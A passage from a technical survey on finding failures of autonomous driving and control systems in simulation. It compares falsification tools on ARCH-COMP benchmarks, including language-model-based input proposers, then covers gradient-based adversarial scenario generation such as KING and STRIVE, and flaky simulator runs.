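| Up to about 10, or a few control points per signal | An hour or more | Little | Not needed | Surrogate refinement |
| Speed and action of several vehicles for each second | About a minute | Some | Not needed | Evolutionary search |
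| New disturbance at each step | Seconds | None | Yes, and the state is readable | RRT |
| New disturbance at each step | Seconds | All of it follows from the seed | By replaying the seeds | Monte Carlo tree search, as in adaptive stress testing |
| New disturbance at each step | Well under a second | Outside the tester's control | No, only a reset | Reinforcement learning |

The pedestrian example belongs in the first row. Annealing took five proposals in the example above, but its start was favourable and its proposals were made up, and most random starts would have put it on the plateau. The 76 uniform samples need no score and no tuning. If they all pass, Bayesian optimization can still use them as its first data, and annealing or CMA-ES can start from the one with the lowest score. In this space, that starting point would be on the plateau if no sample fell in the 12% of settings that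 score below 1, but this is very unlikely with 76 samples.

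## How the search tools compare on shared benchmarks

The main public test of falsification methods is the yearly ARCH competition (ARCH-COMP), which had eight tools in its falsification category in 2026. Khandait and colleagues reported how often each tool found counterexamples and how many simulations it needed. Their tables include uniform random sampling, which is a strong competitor on most requirements.

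### Rules and models

The teams agree on a set of simulated systems, each with one or more STL requirements. Besides the car with an automatic gearbox and the five cars that follow one another, the 2026 set includes a fuel controller, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and the system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. A tool sets only the initial roll, pitch and yaw of the F-16, while for the five cars it sets the lead car's throttle and brake over 100 s.

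Because most of the methods involve chance, a tool runs ten separate searches per requirement, each with a *search budget* of 1,500 simulations. The main result is the *falsification rate*, the share of these searches that find a counterexample. Teams also report the mean and median number of simulations in the successful searches.

Input signals follow one of two rules. Under *instance 1*, each team decides how to build its signals within given limits. Under *instance 2*, all teams use the same format, such as throttle and brake signals that can change every 5 s and stay constant in between. *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) explains that the fixed format makes results easier to compare. It may be a drawback that the comparison then covers only the tools' optimization algorithms. A free choice lets a team build in knowledge of the answer, for example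 by placing control points where a violation needs them. The organizers ask for "reasonable" choices and judge them by common sense.

The input rule can greatly change how hard a requirement is to falsify. Random sampling violated AT5₁, the requirement about staying in first gear after a shift, in all ten searches under instance 2, after 21 simulations on average, but in only one of ten under instance 1. AT5₂, the same requirement for second gear, was easier under instance 1, taking 4 simulations on average compared with 74 under instance 2.

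Teams submit the input signals of their counterexamples, and Tanmay Khandait, who also belongs to one of the competing teams, independently checked them. The check tests whether the inputs stay within the allowed ranges, whether the run breaks the requirement, and whether the reported robustness score agrees with that result. It does not verify the number of simulations, so readers have to trust the teams' own counts.

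### The software

Several tools share parts. S-TaLiRo and Breach are MATLAB toolboxes that build input signals from control points, simulate the system, compute the robustness score and search for inputs that lower it. ARIsTEO and ATheNA build on S-TaLiRo, ForeSee builds on Breach, and FlexiFal uses Breach to compute its scores. Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo and lets users plug in their own search method. Ψ-TaLiRo's main competition entry uses a form of Bayesian optimization.

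FalCAuN allows each input only a few values, such as 0, 50 or 100 for the throttle. It uses simulations to learn a finite-state machine that imitates the system, then uses a model checker to find an input sequence that makes the machine violate the requirement. It can reuse the machine for other requirements on the same system.

FlexiFal trains a decision tree to predict the score from the inputs and tries inputs from the branch with the lowest prediction. Its 2024 version, NNFal, trains a neural network to imitate the system and attacks the network with projected gradient descent, the usual inner solver of adversarial training. On a car-following requirement, NNFal succeeded in nine of ten searches with an average of 1.2 simulations. This average excludes the simulations that produced the training data, which the team treated as a one-time step.

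### Guided search against random sampling

The table shows selected 2026 results under instance 2. Each cell gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means the report has no result.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
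| AT2: engine below 4750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| CC2: last gap reaches 15 within any 30 s | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1) | 10 (15) |
| CC4: last gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 s | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | – | 1 (1,387) |
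| CC5: nested rule on two of the gaps | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 paced beats in 10 s | 6 (576) | 10 (130) | – | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |
| Steam condenser: pressure from 87 to 87.5 | – | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The gearbox and car-following benchmarks have 16 requirements between them. Random sampling broke 13 of these in every search, and for nine of them it needed fewer than 100 simulations on average. It needed an average of only 1.5 simulations for AT5₃, the requirement for third gear. About two thirds of random inputs therefore break AT5₃, so a search method's success on it is almost no evidence of how well the method searches.

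On some benchmarks, guided tools did worse than random sampling. ForeSee never found a violation of CC2, while random sampling found one after 12 simulations on average. ATheNA found a violation of AT2 in every run but needed more than four times as many simulations as random sampling. A guided search can get stuck when its score is misleading, but random sampling is unaffected because it doesn't use the score.

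Guided search helps on AT1 and CC4. Ten random searches of 1,500 simulations each found no counterexample to either. Breaking CC4 requires the gap between the last two cars to drop below 8 at least once in every 5 s stretch for half a minute, which few random inputs achieve. ForeSee and CRLFal each succeeded in eight searches. CRLFal's results are especially good because its team limited each search to 100 simulations. It broke the other 15 requirements for the two systems in every search, but its team submitted no results for the remaining models.

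No tool found a violation of the steam condenser requirement in 2026, but violations exist. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists a tool called FReaK that found one in each of ten searches under instance 1, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simplified model to the simulations and uses a solver to compute the input that comes closest to a violation in that model. Its team did not enter in 2026, and a reader who saw only that year's table might wrongly conclude that the system always meets the requirement.

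### GLLMPro and what a language model already knows

GLLMPro, new in 2026, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs. Its prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the input signals, and the scores of earlier simulations. GPT-5 returns up to eight candidates at a time, with short reasons for them. GLLMPro discards candidates that are malformed, out of range or already tested, simulates the rest and adds their scores to the next prompt. Only simulated candidates count towards the budget.

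GLLMPro falsified AT1 with its first simulation in all ten searches. The prompt contained no scores yet, so the search had no feedback from this particular car. The success must have come from the requirement, the signal names and what GPT-5 had learned in training.

In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a car with the throttle fully open and the brake off for the whole run reaches 120.2 after 20 s, just over the limit. If the throttle starts to close shortly before 20 s, the car reaches only 119.6. Random sampling fails because violations lie in a tiny corner of the search space, though anyone who knows what a throttle does would try that corner first. Under instance 2, four throttle values and four brake values determine the first 20 s. If each had to lie in the most extreme 10% of its range, one random input in 100 million would qualify.

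FalCAuN's results support this explanation, since its short list of allowed values includes the extremes and it also broke AT1 in all ten searches under instance 1. ATheNA's hand-written objective also steers the search towards this corner, but ATheNA never broke AT1. Its annealing steps probably came close to the corner, but not close enough.

The benchmark itself may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The gearbox model comes from a MathWorks example, and researchers have used these requirements for about a decade. The 2024 competition report includes ATheNA's recipe for AT1, and GPT-5 came out in 2025. The AT1 result doesn't show whether GPT-5 relied on memory of the benchmark or on general knowledge about cars.

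Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, which proposes one input at a time. With GPT-5 mini, for six of 21 requirements, its first simulation found a violation in all ten searches. They also used a smaller model to compare prompts with different amounts of information. The barest prompt gave only numbered inputs and scores, without signal names or the requirement. Fuller prompts generally worked better, with the largest gains on the gearbox car. So meaningful information helps, but familiar names could equally help a model recall the benchmark. A cleaner test would compare results on the same system with new, misleading or meaningless names.

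Both tools did worse when the falsifying input was less obvious. GLLMPro broke CC5 in seven of ten searches, while random sampling broke it every time, after 37 simulations on average. On a requirement for the magnet controller, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of ten searches of up to 100 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier also never broke AT5₁ or AT5₄, but this is weaker evidence because random sampling rarely broke them either and needed over 900 simulations when it did.

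For an unfamiliar system, a tester can therefore expect good first guesses from a language model when the signals have informative names and the failure lies where common sense suggests. In the pedestrian example, common sense suggests the thickest fog and the shortest gap. If the gap can vary from 24 to 60 m, this first guess causes a collision. If it can vary from 5 to 60 m, the guess fails because at 5 m the car passes before the pedestrian enters its path. The language model then has to learn from scores like any other search method, and the CC5 result suggests that it may be slower.

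### Counterexamples that failed the check

The check did not confirm all the claimed counterexamples in 2026, for differing reasons. FalCAuN samples the signals only at intervals, every 5 s in the car-following benchmark. If a gap must reach 15 at some point, and it measures 14 at every sample but rises to 16 in between, FalCAuN records a violation even though the real run meets the requirement. The tool can account for the highest and lowest values between samples, but this prevents the error only if the formula has no nested temporal operators. CC4 has three, and the check did not confirm FalCAuN's counterexamples to it.

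Another mismatch came from rounding. One fuel controller requirement applies only to throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs were all below that limit, but some were so close that exporting them rounded them to 61.2, and the checker rejected them as out of range.

The third case, the magnet controller, is unresolved. The checker did not reproduce failures that ARIsTEO and ATheNA had reported for it. In 2025, Khandait and colleagues inspected these failures by hand and judged them correct. The checker's developer had left the competition and nobody had time to find the fault, so that year's table counted the results as valid. The 2026 table instead has a dash in the column for confirmed results.

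### Why the competition has no winner

The organizers name no winner because no tool is best in every case, the teams covered different requirements, and some tools need tuning for each experiment. GLLMPro, for example, has no results for CC4 or the steam condenser. CRLFal, FlexiFal and GLLMPro either support only the fixed input format or used only that format, while FalCAuN entered only under instance 1.

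The tools also rely on different kinds of knowledge from their developers. ATheNA uses reverse-engineered cost functions, while FlexiFal's developers sought, by trial and error, the smallest amount of initial data that still led to a counterexample. The reported counts presumably exclude these tuning runs.

The simulation counts are hard to compare. Ψ-TaLiRo's entry uses a single budget of 1,500 simulations for all the requirements on one system, not 1,500 for each. Its 2026 figures are carried over from 2025 and also appear in the 2024 report. For CC4, the entry lists one success in ten searches, with a mean of 1,387 simulations and a median of 1,500. These figures must include failed searches, because the mean and median of a single successful search would be equal. If the nine failures count as 1,500 each, the successful search took about 373 simulations.

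FalCAuN's counts fell by exactly half between 2024 and 2025 on several requirements, including AT1 (from 896 to 448) and AT2 (from 256 to 128). The search is unlikely to have become exactly twice as fast on each, so its developers probably changed how they count.

Running times would not be enough to compare the tools, because the teams use different computers and versions of MATLAB. The reports used to list the share of total time spent on simulation, but the organizers removed it in 2024 after finding that teams calculated it differently. They had not restored it as of 2026.

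### Benchmarks that nobody has seen before

Old benchmarks favour tools whose developers know those benchmarks well. In 2025 the competition added five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5, made with FalBenchGen. FalBenchGen trains a recurrent neural network on input and output signals chosen to fit a given STL formula, so it can produce new systems with different combinations of logical operators.

The models have one or two inputs between 0 and 1, and their outputs have names such as $b$, which give an engineer or a language model no physical clues. Each run lasts 24 s and inputs may change at most every 6 s, so a search chooses only four or eight numbers. Even so, no tool found a violation of the SB2 requirement in 2025 or 2026.

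Synthetic models are useful for testing whether a search method works without prior knowledge. They are a poor guide to its performance on a particular vehicle, because a trained network may fail in ways that cars and aircraft do not.

### Running a fair comparison

A tester with a new system should begin with random sampling and add a few runs that hold every input at an extreme. For the gearbox car, four runs cover every combination of full or no throttle with full or no brake, and one of them violates AT1. If the random and extreme-input runs find enough counterexamples, a guided search may be unnecessary.

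Comparing tools requires both the falsification rate and the number of simulations, because the number of simulations alone can be misleading. For example, the requirement CCx sets a minimum gap between all the following cars. Under instance 2, ATheNA's successful searches for a violation took 47 simulations on average and random sampling's took 397, but ATheNA succeeded in three searches and random sampling in six.

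A tester can combine the two numbers by asking how many simulations it takes to get one counterexample if every failed search is followed by a new one. With falsification rate $f$, mean $\bar{S}$ for successful searches and budget $B$, the expected total is

$$\bar{S} + \frac{1-f}{f}\,B.$$

The second term is the average number of failed searches before a success, multiplied by the number of simulations each one uses. For CCx, ATheNA needs about 3,550 simulations and random sampling about 1,400. For CC5, GLLMPro needs about 890 and random sampling about 37. Ten searches give only a rough estimate of $f$, and a difference between three and six successes could easily be chance, so telling tools with close results apart takes more searches.

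Khandait and colleagues state in the 2025 report that nobody ran random sampling on the F-16 or the steam condenser under instance 1. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison table lists zero successes out of ten for both instead of marking the results as missing, which makes the requirements look harder for random sampling than anyone has shown.

The most informative comparisons use requirements that random sampling cannot violate, or violates only sometimes. AT1 meets this condition, but a single obvious input violates it, so it tests knowledge of cars more than search. CC4, CCx, the steam condenser and SB2 are better choices.

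## Using gradients through the simulator

Most of the search methods described so far use only one number from each run, the final score. The gradient of the score from the same run would also show how a small change to each parameter raises or lowers the score. This gradient is harder to get than the one in adversarial training, because the parameters affect the score through a whole simulated drive.

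The formulas in the pedestrian example are simple enough to differentiate by hand. At a fog of 0.9 and a gap of 40 m, the score is 0.53. Shortening the gap by a metre lowers the score by 0.067, and thickening the fog by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.03. In fog this thick, the score is linear in the gap, so these values are enough to calculate that it reaches zero at 32.03 m. A second run at 32 m is a counterexample.

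However, the gradient is zero on the plateau, where the car stops in time and the score is always 1, so a gradient search that starts there can't move.

### What has to be differentiable

In each time step of a simulation, a renderer $R$ turns the state $s_t$ (the positions and speeds of all vehicles) into what the tested car senses. The driving policy $\pi$ turns that into an action $a_t$. A motion model $\kappa$ then computes the next state from the current one, the tested car's action and the actions $u_t$ that the tester has chosen for the other vehicles:

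$$a_t = \pi(R(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = \kappa(s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

A change in the current state affects the next one in two ways:

$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{d s_t} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial s_t}}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial R}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_t}}_{\text{indirect path}}.$$

The direct path covers what happens if the tested car keeps doing the same thing, and the indirect path covers its reaction. *Backpropagation* multiplies these terms from the end of the run back to the beginning and gives the derivative for every chosen action in one pass. With many parameters, this saves many simulator runs. Steering and accelerating four cars over 80 time steps takes 640 numbers, and changing them one at a time would take 640 extra runs for a single gradient.

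Vehicle motion is usually easy to differentiate. A *kinematic bicycle model* treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel and computes its path from steering and acceleration with smooth formulas. If a car accelerates 1 m/s² harder for a quarter of a second, it goes 0.25 m/s faster from then on and is 2.5 m further along ten seconds later.

Other parts of a simulation can break the gradient:

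- **Collisions.** Speeds change abruptly when vehicles touch, and a yes-or-no collision signal is flat everywhere else. Searches therefore usually minimize the distance between vehicles and stop at the first contact.
- **Occlusion.** A pixel shows either the van or the pedestrian behind it. Moving the van slightly changes nothing for most pixels and swaps one colour for another at the edge. Standard graphics engines, including CARLA's, provide no gradient at all.
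- **Discrete events.** A traffic light changes, a gearbox shifts, or a planner picks one of several possible paths. The derivative is zero until the switch and undefined at it.
- **Long horizons.** If every step magnifies a small change by 10%, 80 steps magnify it about 2,000 times. If every step shrinks it by 10%, about 1/4,600 of it remains. Early actions then seem to matter enormously or hardly at all.

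### KING and its shortcut

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, asked whether a useful gradient needs all of these parts. Their method simulates 20 s of driving in 80 steps, with the tested car reacting normally. It then backpropagates along only the direct path, through the bicycle model, and adjusts the steering and acceleration of the other cars. It repeats this until the tested car collides or time runs out. An attempt fails if any of the other cars leaves the road or hits another of them.

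The method minimizes a cost with three parts:

$$\mathcal{C} = \underbrace{\min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_t d(s_t^0, s_t^i)}_{\text{approach the tested car}} \;-\; \lambda \underbrace{\min\Big(\min_{i,j,t} d(s_t^i, s_t^j),\, \tau\Big)}_{\text{keep the other cars apart}} \;+\; \gamma \underbrace{\sum_{i,t} g(s_t^i)}_{\text{stay on the road}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the outlines of two vehicles, car 0 is the tested car, and $i$ and $j$ are two of the other cars. The first part is the tested car's average distance to whichever other car is closest on average, so the search doesn't send every car towards the tested car. The second part penalizes other cars that come within a safety margin $\tau$ of each other. The third part grows as the other cars near the edge of the drivable area. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ balance the parts.

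The first part of the cost averages the distance over the run, whereas a robustness score would use the smallest distance. A car that follows 10 m behind throughout therefore gets a lower cost than one that passes within 1 m and is otherwise 30 m away. An advantage of averaging is that every moment of the run contributes to the gradient.

Leaving out the indirect path can mislead the search. Suppose the other car drives ahead of the tested car and brakes 1 m/s² harder for 2 s. If the tested car did not react, the gap would shrink by 2 m, as the direct path predicts. If the tested car reacts after 0.5 s and also brakes 1 m/s² harder, the gap shrinks by only 0.9 m. If it instead brakes 2 m/s² harder after the same delay, the gap grows by 0.25 m, so the direct path has the wrong sign. The next simulation includes the real reaction, which limits the damage, but the direct path is less reliable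 when the tested car reacts well. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect path to matter more as driving policies become harder to attack.

### How much the gradient helped

Hanselmann and colleagues compared KING with black-box methods on AIM-BEV, a planner that learned to drive by imitation and receives a top-down map of the true positions of all vehicles. They used 80 routes in CARLA towns, each run with one, two and four other cars, for 240 cases. Each method had 180 s per case on one graphics processor. Since every part of this setup is differentiable, they could also test the full gradient. The last column of the table lists the approximate number of iterations each method could run in 180 s, calculated from its average time per iteration.

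| Method | Collisions, one other car | Collisions, four other cars | Collisions, all cases | Seconds per iteration | Iterations in 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 1.38 | 130 |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 1.73 | 104 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 1.40 | 129 |
| Full gradient | 78.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% | 3.27 | 55 |
| KING, direct path only | 86.3% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 1.90 | 95 |

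KING caused a collision in 198 of the 240 cases and CMA-ES, the best black-box method, in 164. The difference is 14 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives in relative terms as a "20% higher success rate". The full gradient is more accurate than KING's, but it takes so long to compute that the search using it completed only 55 iterations and found fewer collisions.

Random search did about as well as the guided black-box methods. It found 160 collisions, four fewer than CMA-ES and a few more than Bayesian optimization. With four other cars, it beat both. The budget was probably too small for the guided methods to learn much. With its default settings, CMA-ES would draw 23 samples per round to optimize 640 parameters, so the budget would allow about five rounds. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts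 the practical limit of black-box optimization at about 20 parameters, and even KING's smallest problem has 160 parameters.

Two methods borrowed from attacks on image classifiers also did no better than random search. SimBA, which changes the input at random and keeps improvements, found collisions in 64.2% of cases. Bandit-TD, which estimates a gradient from extra runs, found them in only 29.6%.

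Many cases were easy, probably because the other cars' initial routes already passed close to the tested car. Random search took an average of 9.7 s, or about seven runs, to find collisions in half of the cases, and KING took 7.8 s. KING's advantage therefore comes mostly from the harder cases. Its lead over the best black-box method also falls in heavier traffic, from 19 percentage points with one other car to 10 with four.

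Hanselmann and colleagues also attacked TransFuser, which drives using cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. KING works without a gradient from CARLA's renderer, which has none, and it caused collisions in at least 80% of the scenarios that included four other cars. They did not run the black-box methods on TransFuser, so this result shows that the shortcut works with a real renderer but not how much it improves on them.

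### The expert filter and the retrained planner

To remove unavoidable collisions, Hanselmann and colleagues had a rule-based expert drive each scenario and kept only those in which it did not crash. For both planners, the expert found no safe alternative in around 20% of the scenarios.

The filter may reject some solvable scenarios, because the expert collided on 3.7% of the dense intersection routes in a separate benchmark. It may also accept some scenarios that are unfair to a car that has to rely on its sensors, because the expert predicts the other cars' movements using information that the tested car lacks. The collision rates in the table include the unsolvable cases.

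The filter left about 300 scenarios for AIM-BEV. Hanselmann and colleagues held out 20% of these and fine-tuned the planner on the expert's driving in the rest, with or without the ordinary driving data from its original training.

| Fine-tuning data | Collisions on held-out KING scenarios | Collisions on hand-made intersection scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving only | 57.1% | 19.5% |
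| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The drop in crash rate from 100% to 28.6% overstates the benefit. The planner started at 100% because the held-out set contained only scenarios in which it had crashed. The other cars also repeat the same movements whatever the tested car does, so a planner that merely arrives a second earlier may avoid the collision. Rong and colleagues call this closed-loop drift. Fine-tuning on ordinary data alone, which contains no such emergencies, cut the crash rate to 57.1%. Only the further drop to 28.6% is clearly due to the new scenarios.

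The intersection scenarios are better evidence because KING did not generate them and they come from a town the attack had not used. Training on a mixture of KING scenarios and ordinary data cut collisions there from about 14 of 82 routes to about 7, while ordinary data alone did not help. Training only on KING scenarios gave even fewer collisions, but route completion was lower, at 91.9% compared with 94.4% for the mixture.

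### Keeping the traffic believable

KING took its description of the other cars' movements from an earlier black-box method, *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021). *AdvSim* started from recorded traffic, changed the paths of nearby vehicles within the limits of a bicycle model, and edited the recorded LiDAR data to match, including the shadows behind vehicles. It could therefore find failures in detection as well as in planning, and it generated over 4,000 scenarios for a range of driving systems.

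AdvSim ensures that every scenario has at least one safe path without using an expert, because it does not let the altered vehicles collide with the human driver's original trajectory. But it simulates the sensor data along a fixed path for the tested car, so if the car brakes early, the next LiDAR scan does not reflect this. KING, by contrast, runs in a closed loop.

A bicycle model keeps a car's movements physically possible, but they may still be movements a driver wouldn't make. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network represents each vehicle's future movement as a short list of numbers. The paper's method, STRIVE, runs its gradient search on those numbers and penalizes lists to which the network assigns low probability.

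STRIVE treats the tested planner as a black box. In each iteration it runs the planner in the current traffic, then adjusts the traffic model's prediction of the tested car until it matches what the planner did. The gradient passes through this prediction instead of the planner. KING doesn't need this prediction because it measures distances to the tested car's actual path.

The recordings contain no collisions, so a strong penalty on unlikely traffic made it hard to cause any. STRIVE therefore relaxes the penalty for the vehicle closest to colliding. At a single moment with one vehicle 2 m from the tested car and another 5 m away, its formula gives the nearer one 95% of the attack and 5% of the penalty. The farther vehicle keeps 95% of the penalty and drives normally. A second optimization then looks for a path that would have kept the tested car safe, and Rempe and colleagues discard scenarios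 that have none.

Newer methods often replace STRIVE's network with a *diffusion model*, which generates traffic by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the program uses the gradient of an objective, such as the distance to the tested car, to shift the trajectories slightly towards danger. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between attack strength and realistic driving that Rempe and colleagues found.

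Guidance of this kind needs a cost that has a gradient. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) wanted to optimize for collisions that are the tested car's own fault, which are only known after the simulation has run. So they used reinforcement learning instead, training a diffusion model to place one extra vehicle and choose its destination. Averaged over 12 combinations of driving policies, own-fault collisions rose from 0.15% in recorded scenes to 0.97%, and situations less than 3 s from a collision rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. They compared this with plain sampling in only one combination, where drawing about eight scenes from the same model without this training and keeping the most dangerous one worked as well.

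These rates are far below KING's, partly because the added vehicle only starts in an awkward place and then drives normally, and partly because the tested drivers were competent. The most robust driver, a rule-based planner, never had an own-fault collision rate above 0.61%. Wu and colleagues report that the learned failures did not transfer to other driving policies, so a tester has to repeat the training for each one.

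### Larger simulators and stronger planners

Current planners often use images from several cameras, so a realistic test has to render those images. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) needed about 1.4 GPU-hours to render one 5.4-second scene from six cameras. They considered it infeasible to backpropagate through that renderer, so they removed the renderer from the search.

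They first checked how SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two camera-based planners, fail on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop collision benchmark. In about 96% of the collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle. They therefore built a *surrogate* of each planner by copying the part that plans the path and training a small network to produce its input from true positions instead of camera images. DiffusionDrive chooses the best of several paths. This discrete choice would block the gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

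The gradient can then flow through both the bicycle model and the planner's reaction, so the search includes the indirect path that KING leaves out. The search ran separately for different approach angles and timings, because a single gradient search tends to find the same failure repeatedly. A geometric solver rejected the 15% of attacks that left no escape after a 1 s reaction delay.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours for 50 scenes per planner, plus 70 to render them. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a gradient-free search with the real planner would have taken about 4,300. That estimate assumes that each candidate is rendered, at about 60 candidates per scene, so the difference does not show how gradients compare with black-box search. A black-box search on the same surrogate would also have avoided rendering every candidate, but they did not test one.

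The surrogate was only partly accurate. On ordinary driving data, 60% of the collisions it predicted for SparseDrive and 67% of those it predicted for DiffusionDrive also occurred with the real planner, and it missed a little under half of the real collisions. In the 50 rendered attack scenes, the real SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 and the real DiffusionDrive in 26. A surrogate that receives true positions can't find failures of perception. In the pedestrian example, it would receive the pedestrian's position however thick the fog was, so it would miss every collision that happens only because of thick fog.

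Some recent generators use no gradients. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs recorded streets as editable 3D scenes and uses a path planner from robotics to put another vehicle on a collision course. The path planner found a feasible path in 979 of 1,060 attempts. It plans the collision against the human driver's recorded path, so a driving system under test that drives differently may not collide.

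*RADIUM* (2024) offers more direct evidence for gradients, from robot swarms, drone formations and other control problems. It differentiates through simulation and rendering, and reports up to 10 times lower cost and up to 2 times fewer iterations than gradient-free methods. These are best cases on different systems. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tests its diffusion-based attacks on three driving policies, but two of them follow fixed rules.

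KING's comparison therefore remains the clearest evidence for using gradients in driving, but it tested a 2022 planner that received perfect positions. It is not yet known whether gradients would still beat black-box search on an equal budget against a strong camera-based planner. The newer work does show that approximations needing little compute make gradients usable with computationally demanding renderers.

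Random sampling and gradients also work well together. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) reports this for planning a car's own actions, where sampling finds good actions by chance and gradients improve them. In the pedestrian example, with gaps from 24 to 60 m, random sampling takes about five runs on average to land off the plateau. One gradient step on the gap then almost always gives a counterexample. The combination takes about six runs, compared with 26 for random sampling alone.

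## Checking that a failure found in simulation is real

A counterexample found in simulation may come from a fault in the simulator, or it may be a collision that occurs in only one run out of twenty, so testers check it before changing the car. They start with the easiest checks: running the same scenario again, varying it slightly and watching the recording for simulator faults. Then they work out who was at fault and whether the car could have avoided the collision. They rerun failures that pass these checks in a more faithful simulator, or just a different one, and take the most serious to a test track. The ARCH competition's own check only reruns the scenario in the model that produced the failure.

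### Running the same scenario again

Many driving simulators don't produce the same run every time, even with a fixed random seed, though in theory they should. A test is *flaky* if it passes in some runs and fails in others with the scenario and car unchanged. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists causes including physics computation, image rendering and concurrency, where parts of the software run at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run.

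Timing problems can also come from the link between the simulator and the system under test. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) connected a pedestrian-warning system to the simulator Pro-SiVIC, which sent new data every 40 ms. The receiving program was too slow and missed about one message in five. The researchers ran every scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

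Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common flaky tests are. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of five combinations of simulator and driving software, except the one with TransFuser, which was slow and got 100. They ran every test ten times. Four of the combinations had four requirements: stay in lane, keep away from other vehicles, keep away from fixed objects, and reach the destination in time. The last column gives the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs, as a range from the least to the most affected requirement.

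| Simulator | Driving software | Minutes per run | Tests with a changing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | CARLA's built-in driver | 1.5 | 4–16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, built from separate modules | 5.6 | 0–6% |
| CARLA | TransFuser, a single neural network | 12 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG | BeamNG's built-in driver | 2 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG | The same driver, alone on a one-lane road | 1 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver, so most of the flakiness in those rows came with traffic, weather and a more complicated road. Scores vary more often than verdicts. With CARLA's built-in driver, the smallest distance to another vehicle changed noticeably in about 65% of tests, while the verdict on that requirement changed in 6%. Score changes affect a search that follows the score even when the verdict stays the same.

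Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) later found a similar contrast between simulators. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, they judged 31.3% of their benchmark scenarios potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator.

One response is to discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% it observed. This can lose real failures. In Amini and colleagues' tests with Pylot, a random search that ran each test once found 19 violations of the rule on distance to other vehicles, while a search that ran each test ten times found 66. In the second search, 64 tests passed in some runs and failed in others, so discarding flaky tests would have left only about two violations to investigate. If both searches used the same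 tests, the flaky ones failed in roughly a quarter of their runs on average.

The paper's figures for CARLA's built-in driver are harder to use because they can't all describe the same kind of test. On the same rule, they show 645 tests failing in at least one of ten runs and none failing in a single run, yet only 66 tests with a changing verdict.

A scenario that fails in a quarter of its runs will pass a single rerun 75% of the time, but will pass ten in a row only 6% of the time. Ten reruns are therefore a reasonable default when runs take little compute. The run that found the failure shouldn't count towards the failure rate, because the search selected it for failing. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each fail in 5% of runs. A search that runs each once will report about 50 counterexamples, and each of those will pass 19 of its next 20 runs on average.

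Ten runs of TransFuser take two hours, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from the scenario's settings and one run's scores, whether a test is flaky. On three of the five combinations, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaky tests caught.) A tester could then repeat only the tests the classifier flags.

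### Small changes, and faults in the recording

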